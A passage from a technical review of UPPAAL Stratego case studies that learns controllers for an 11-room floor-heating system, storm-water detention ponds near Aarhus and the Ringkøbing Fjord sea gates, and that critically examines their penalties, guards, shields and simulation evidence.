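Sampling may not be the best method for this pump. More oil at the start of a period means more oil at the end, so the corner method for monotone systems could find every move. The consumption rate changes only at whole seconds, which are cell boundaries at γ = 0.1, so the method works if the controller also makes its decisions at multiples of 0.1 seconds. It would need no more simulations than sampling with n = 2, which took 32 minutes, and the shield would be provably safe in the model at every decision. The added moves might make the game too cautious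 at this γ, and the proof would then require smaller cells.

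## Simulated case studies: floor heating, storm water and sea gates

The oil pump supplies a machine that repeats the same 20-second cycle, so one strategy can control the pump indefinitely. Heating systems, storm-water ponds and sea gates depend on the weather, and a strategy that covered every possible forecast would be too large to learn. The Aalborg researchers therefore have UPPAAL Stratego learn a new strategy whenever new measurements or forecasts arrive. These systems change slowly enough to leave minutes or hours to learn each strategy.

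### Learning with a moving horizon

Goorden, Jensen and colleagues, in *STOMPC*, describe software that automates this process:

1. Measure the current state of the system.
2. Enter the measurements and the latest forecast into the model.
3. Learn a strategy that minimises the expected cost from this state up to a fixed time ahead, called the horizon.
4. Apply the strategy's first action for one control period.
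5. Repeat from step 1.

Engineers call this model predictive control. Each round starts from the true state, so prediction errors do not build up in the model. But a new strategy can correct the effects of an error only if some available action still helps. A strategy computed only up to the horizon may also leave the system in a state where failure soon afterwards is unavoidable. The oil pump's limit on the volume at the end of each cycle prevents this, but the cost functions in the studies below contain no similar limit.

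Safety requirements can be added to this process as a penalty, a guard or a shield. A guard is a condition in the model that disables an action whenever the current measurements meet it. Unlike a shield, a guard does not depend on whether the controller can still keep the system safe after the action.

| System | Decision every | Horizon | New strategy | Treatment of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
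| Floor heating | 15 min | 45 min | Every 15 min | No safety requirement |
| One pond (2021) | 1 hour | 3 days | Learned once | Condition in the learning query |
| Three ponds | 1 hour | 6 hours | Every hour | Penalty |
| Sea gates | 10 min | 3 days | Every 6 hours planned, learned once in tests | Penalty and guards |

### Eleven valves in a family house

The floor-heating project concerns an 11-room house in northern Denmark. Each room has a hot-water loop with its own valve. *Optimal Controller Synthesis with Application to Floor Heating* (Lux and Srba, 2018) explains that wireless sensors report the temperatures every 15 minutes. The existing controller then opens the valve of every room that is below its target temperature. It does not account for the weather forecast, the heat that passes between rooms or the limited water pressure. If too many valves are open, water circulates only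 through the shortest pipes and not through the living room's, which are the longest.

In the researchers' model, the temperature Tᵢ of room i changes at the rate

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ) + Bᵢ(T_out − Tᵢ) + Σⱼ Hⱼᵢvⱼ.

The first sum is the heat exchanged with other rooms, which depends on which doors are open. The second term is the exchange with the outside air. The last sum is the heat from the pipes, including those that pass under room i on their way to other rooms; vⱼ is 1 if valve j is open and 0 if it is closed. The learner minimises discomfort, which is the squared difference between each room's temperature and its target, weighted by the room's importance and added up over time.

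Eleven valves have 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible settings, which gives about 8.6 billion sequences over three control periods. When Stratego chose settings for all 11 valves at once, it found sensible ones for only the first two periods and then left the heating off. In 2016, the Aalborg researchers therefore split the valves into a group of five and a group of six. Stratego first learns a strategy for the five while a simple controller operates the six. It then learns a strategy for the six while the new strategy operates the five.

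Over three periods, the two groups have only 32,768 and 262,144 possible sequences. The groups share the available water pressure in proportion to the current discomfort in each part of the house. The method does not guarantee the best overall strategy, because each group adapts to what the other is doing.

The researchers compared the split learner with a controller that tried all 2,048 settings for the next period, which took 170 seconds. Trying every combination of settings for two periods would take about four days. The split learner achieved similar comfort about ten times faster. On simulated spring days, it closed the valves earlier than the other controllers because the forecast showed that outside air would soon warm the house.

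Agesen, Larsen and colleagues, in *Toolchain for User-Centered Intelligent Floor Heating Control*, tested the method on a simulated version of the house with three days of winter weather from five cities. They also repeated the test with errors of up to 20% in the model's heat-exchange constants:

| Weather | Discomfort, existing controller | Discomfort, Stratego | Reduction | Reduction with wrong constants | Energy saved |
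|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aalborg | 14,583 | 8,342 | 43% | 41% | 11% |
| Anadyr | 2,385,515 | 1,483,272 | 38% | 37% | 2% |
| Ankara | 17,985 | 10,464 | 42% | 42% | 10% |
| Minneapolis | 22,052 | 12,175 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Murmansk | 399,421 | 187,941 | 53% | 52% | 6% |

The paper rounds some of these percentages down. Discomfort is calculated from squared differences, so a 43% reduction means the typical deviation from the target fell by only about 24%. In Anadyr, in the Russian Far East, the heating probably could not keep the house warm under either controller.

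This is the best test of forecast errors in any of these studies, because Stratego received real forecasts while Agesen and colleagues calculated the discomfort from the actual weather. A wrong forecast makes a room slightly too warm or too cold for a while, and the next strategy can correct it.

The system needs no shield for this purpose, and missing the temperature targets is merely penalized. Its only protection is that the simple controller takes over if Stratego does not deliver a new strategy in time. A controller can be guaranteed to reach its temperature targets in such a house. Le Coënt, Fribourg and colleagues work backwards from a target temperature range to find the states from which a controller is certain to reach it, and they applied this method to an 11-room floor-heating system. According to Agesen and colleagues, an earlier version of the method took about 20 hours to compute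 a controller for this house, which is too long to repeat every 15 minutes.

It is unclear whether the learned controller ever heated the real house. Agesen and colleagues connected it to the same model of gateway, relay box and valves, but simulated the rooms. According to an undated abstract, *Comfort and Energy Optimization for Floor Heating Systems*, the researchers were then implementing the method in a real house in Aalborg. The comfort gain of about 40% in *STOMPC* comes from a simulated house.

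In the later paper *Towards Model-Driven Heat Pump Control in a Multi-Story Building*, Hasrat, Andersen and colleagues used a year of measurements from six occupied apartments that share a heat pump and a 200-litre hot-water tank. They found that a Stratego controller would reduce energy costs by 43% compared with the installed control while keeping the apartments as comfortable. They recommend re-estimating the model's constants regularly because a building's thermal behaviour changes. A shield computed once from such a model could become outdated for the same reason.

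### Keeping a pond full without letting it overflow

A storm-water pond collects rain from streets and roofs and releases it gradually into a stream. Pollutants settle while the water stands, so a fuller pond cleans the water better but has less room for the next rain. *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) models the Vilhelmsborg Skov pond south of Aarhus, whose outlet releases a fixed 95 litres a second.

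Their model first calculates the depth S of rainwater lying on the surrounding urban area, and from that the volume V of water in the pond:

dS/dt = rain − kS,

dV/dt = kSA − Q_out.

Here A is the size of the urban area, k determines how quickly the water runs off, and Q_out is the outflow. The volume stays constant when the pond is full and more water flows in than out, because the excess overflows. The rain follows a record of three days in September 2019, but the length of each dry or wet spell and the intensity of the rain vary randomly by up to 10%. Once an hour, the controller sets the outflow to 0.25, 1 or 1.5 times the fixed rate. The sedimentation cost grows by 1 − w/W per minute, where w is the water level and W is the maximum level.

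The pond overflows at 300 cm above its permanent level. When the water started at 100 cm, the pond with the fixed outlet overflowed in one of ten plotted runs, and for 1.8 minutes on average. With the learned strategy it did not overflow in any of ten runs, but the sedimentation cost was 22% higher. When the water started at 0 cm, with less danger of overflow, the learned strategy reduced that cost by 18%. For a start at 150 cm, the tool found no strategy that met the condition.

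According to a footnote, the researchers put the condition of no overflow into the learning query, although the paper describes Stratego's usual method of learning within a safe strategy. The query works from simulated runs, so it does not prove that the pond will never overflow. At 99% confidence, ten runs without an overflow are compatible with an overflow probability of up to 41%. Likewise, the failure from 150 cm shows only that the learner found no suitable strategy, although the paper concludes that none exists and suggests using such results as flood warnings. The strategies that TIGA computed for a pond in 2023 are proved safe, but only for the next five hours.

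The printed measurements also cannot produce the reported overflow. The five rain events total 4.4 to 6.5 mm. With the paper's urban area of 0.59 hectares and pond surface of 5,572 m², all of that rain would raise the pond by less than a centimetre. At least one printed value or unit must therefore differ from what the simulation used. The results may still be a fair comparison of the two controllers in the simulated pond, but they are weak evidence about the risk at Vilhelmsborg Skov.

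A journal article on the same problem, *Optimal control strategies for stormwater detention ponds* (2024), treats overflow as something to minimise. In a period of heavy rain, a pond with a fixed outlet had a 10% to 19% probability of overflowing. The learned strategies reduced this to less than 5%, which is still more risk than any shield would allow. In one heavy-rain scenario, relearning during operation reduced the duration of overflow by 95% and improved sedimentation by 29%.

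### Three ponds on one stream

Several ponds can flood a stream by releasing water at the same time. In *Compositional Control Synthesis for Water Management System*, Kim, Larsen and colleagues simulated three ponds on the Giber Å, a stream near Aarhus. Every hour, Stratego used a six-hour forecast to learn new outlet settings. The cost function multiplied any overflow by a large constant, such as 10,000.

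The researchers compared a single controller for all three ponds with two kinds of separate controllers. In the compositional version, Stratego learns each pond's strategy while the other ponds follow their latest strategies, much as it does for the two groups of valves. In the decentralised version, each controller ignores the other ponds. The test covered 12 hours of intense rain:

| Control | Overflow from ponds | Overflow from stream | Learning time with 1,000 runs |
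|---|---|---|---|
| Single controller | 0 m³ | 0 m³ | 955 min |
| Compositional | 0 m³ | 0 m³ | 503 min |
| Decentralised | 6,019 m³ | 0 m³ | 379 min |
| Outlets fixed fully open | 0 m³ | 12,690 m³ | none |
| Outlets fixed half open | 3,826 m³ | 9,443 m³ | none |

The decentralised controllers let the ponds overflow despite the penalty. They also had the best sedimentation scores, because an overflowing pond is full and a full pond gets the best possible score.

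If the learning times cover all 12 hourly updates, the single controller took about 80 minutes per update, which is too slow for a real pond. The compositional method took about 42 minutes, but with 3,000 training runs it would have taken about 84 minutes and also been too slow.

Forecast errors are more serious here than in a heated house because a pond can fill quickly. Each simulated pond holds about 1,400 m³, and a quarter of its 40-hectare catchment is paved or built over. If no water left the pond, 14 mm of rain on those surfaces would fill it from empty, and the sedimentation cost encourages the controller to keep it partly full. A cloudburst missing from the forecast could therefore fill a pond before the next strategy had time to lower the water level. The simulations did not test this danger properly, because their forecasts differed from the recorded rain by at most 10%.

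In *Controlling Stormwater Detention Ponds under Partial Observability* (Kim, Larsen and colleagues), random errors in the measured water level raised the total cost by 4% to 16%, depending on the size of the errors. The same paper describes the 2021 method as minimising a cost that balances pollution against overflow, which suggests that the 2021 study had no separate safety proof. All these pond results come from simulation, and the paper leaves calibration with measurements from Vilhelmsborg Skov to future work.

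### The gates of Ringkøbing Fjord

Ringkøbing Fjord is a shallow basin of 290 km² on Denmark's west coast. Fourteen gates at the town of Hvide Sande separate it from the North Sea, and human operators decide when to open them. Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, used Stratego to learn a controller that opens no gates, one gate or all 14, with a new decision every 10 minutes. They derived three safety requirements from information provided by the Danish Coastal Authority:

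| Requirement | Method |
|---|---|
| Keep the fjord between 0 and 25 cm above the Danish reference level | Penalty of 1,000,000 per minute outside the range |
| Let in sea water only if the wind is strong enough to mix it, at about 8 m/s (one gate may stay open for fish) | Guard |
| Close the gates if the two water levels differ by more than 1 m, which could damage them | Guard |

A guard suits the last two requirements because closing the gates restores safety immediately. It is not completely reliable, since the model checks the wind and water levels only every 10 minutes and they can cross a limit between checks. The cost function also includes smaller penalties for moving the gates, making boats wait and blocking fish.

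The model estimates the flow through the gates as K·A·√|Δh|, where A is the area of the opening, Δh is the difference in water level, and K depends on the direction of flow. It adds the month's average inflow from streams and divides the total by the fjord's area to get the change in level.

Kristjansen and colleagues tested the method on three three-day periods from 2018. For each one, they trained three controllers on 6,000 simulated episodes each and kept the best. Training one controller took about 60 minutes, which fits easily between forecasts that arrive every six hours. The comparison was with a fixed set of rules based on the authority's guidelines:

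| Sea level | Time in range, rules | Lowest and highest level, rules | Time in range, learned | Lowest and highest level, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 63.2% | −0.1 and 7.3 cm | 100% | 4.0 and 7.6 cm |
| Low | 82.0% | −0.2 and 14.7 cm | 100% | 3.5 and 14.7 cm |
| High | 76.9% | 5.5 and 27.0 cm | 100% | 6.0 and 17.2 cm |

The difference is smaller than it looks from the percentages. In the first two periods, the rules let the fjord fall only 1 or 2 mm below the range. They drain the fjord whenever its level is above 0 cm and the sea is lower, so they leave no margin at the lower limit. Closing the gates at 1 cm would probably have prevented these violations. The high-water period is better evidence for learning, because the rules let the level rise 2 cm above the limit while the learned controller kept it almost 8 cm below. But the learned controllers moved the gates more often,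 about 40 times in the normal period compared with 26 for the rules.

The test was also easy, because each controller trained on almost exactly the weather it later faced. The researchers used the recorded sea levels and winds as the forecast, with random errors of at most 0.5 cm and 0.5 m/s during training and none in the final test. The 100 test runs for each controller differed only in when boats arrived, and no controller learned a new strategy partway through. The study shows that Stratego can learn fast enough for this task, but it does not show how well the controllers would cope with a storm that arrives earlier or lasts longer than predicted.

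### What the penalty leaves to the learner

The researchers varied the penalty from 10 to 1,000,000 per minute to see how its size affects safety, and trained 50 controllers for each combination of penalty and period. The worst of the 900 controllers was outside the safe range for about 0.55% of the time, or 24 minutes in three days, and only by millimetres. Almost all violations occurred with penalties below 1,000.

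With the smallest penalty, 24 minutes outside the range counted as much as 12 changes to the gates, so a learner may allow the violation to avoid moving the gates. Larger penalties nearly eliminated violations in these tests, but boats waited longer, in the worst cases for more than 40 minutes. Kristjansen and colleagues call the choice of weights a political matter. This is reasonable for boats, fish and wear on the gates, but a penalty also allows the water level to be traded off against them.

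They leave a shield to future work and cite the 2023 method of Brorholt and colleagues. A guard cannot replace a shield for the water level, because the gates may be unable to lower it once it is too high. In January, the streams raise the fjord by about 2.6 cm a day on average. If the level is 24 cm and the sea stays higher than the fjord, the fjord passes 25 cm after about nine hours even with every gate closed, and opening the gates makes it rise faster. A shield would have to make the controller drain the fjord before the sea rises.

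Such a shield could allow for any sea level within a stated distance of the forecast, and the tool could rebuild it for each new forecast. It would need a very fine grid, because the fjord rises by only about 0.18 mm between decisions when the gates are closed in January. On a grid with 1 mm cells, the opponent could raise the level by a whole cell each time, which adds up to 14 cm a day instead of 2.6 cm. Cells of 0.02 mm would nearly eliminate this error. A grid of water level and time would then have about 5.4 million cells over three days, fewer than the finest grid for the power converter.

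The shield would also need a better model of the fjord. The current model assumes a flat water surface, but Kristjansen and colleagues note that strong wind can make sensor readings in different parts of the fjord differ by 70 cm, almost three times the width of the safe range. People still operate the gates.
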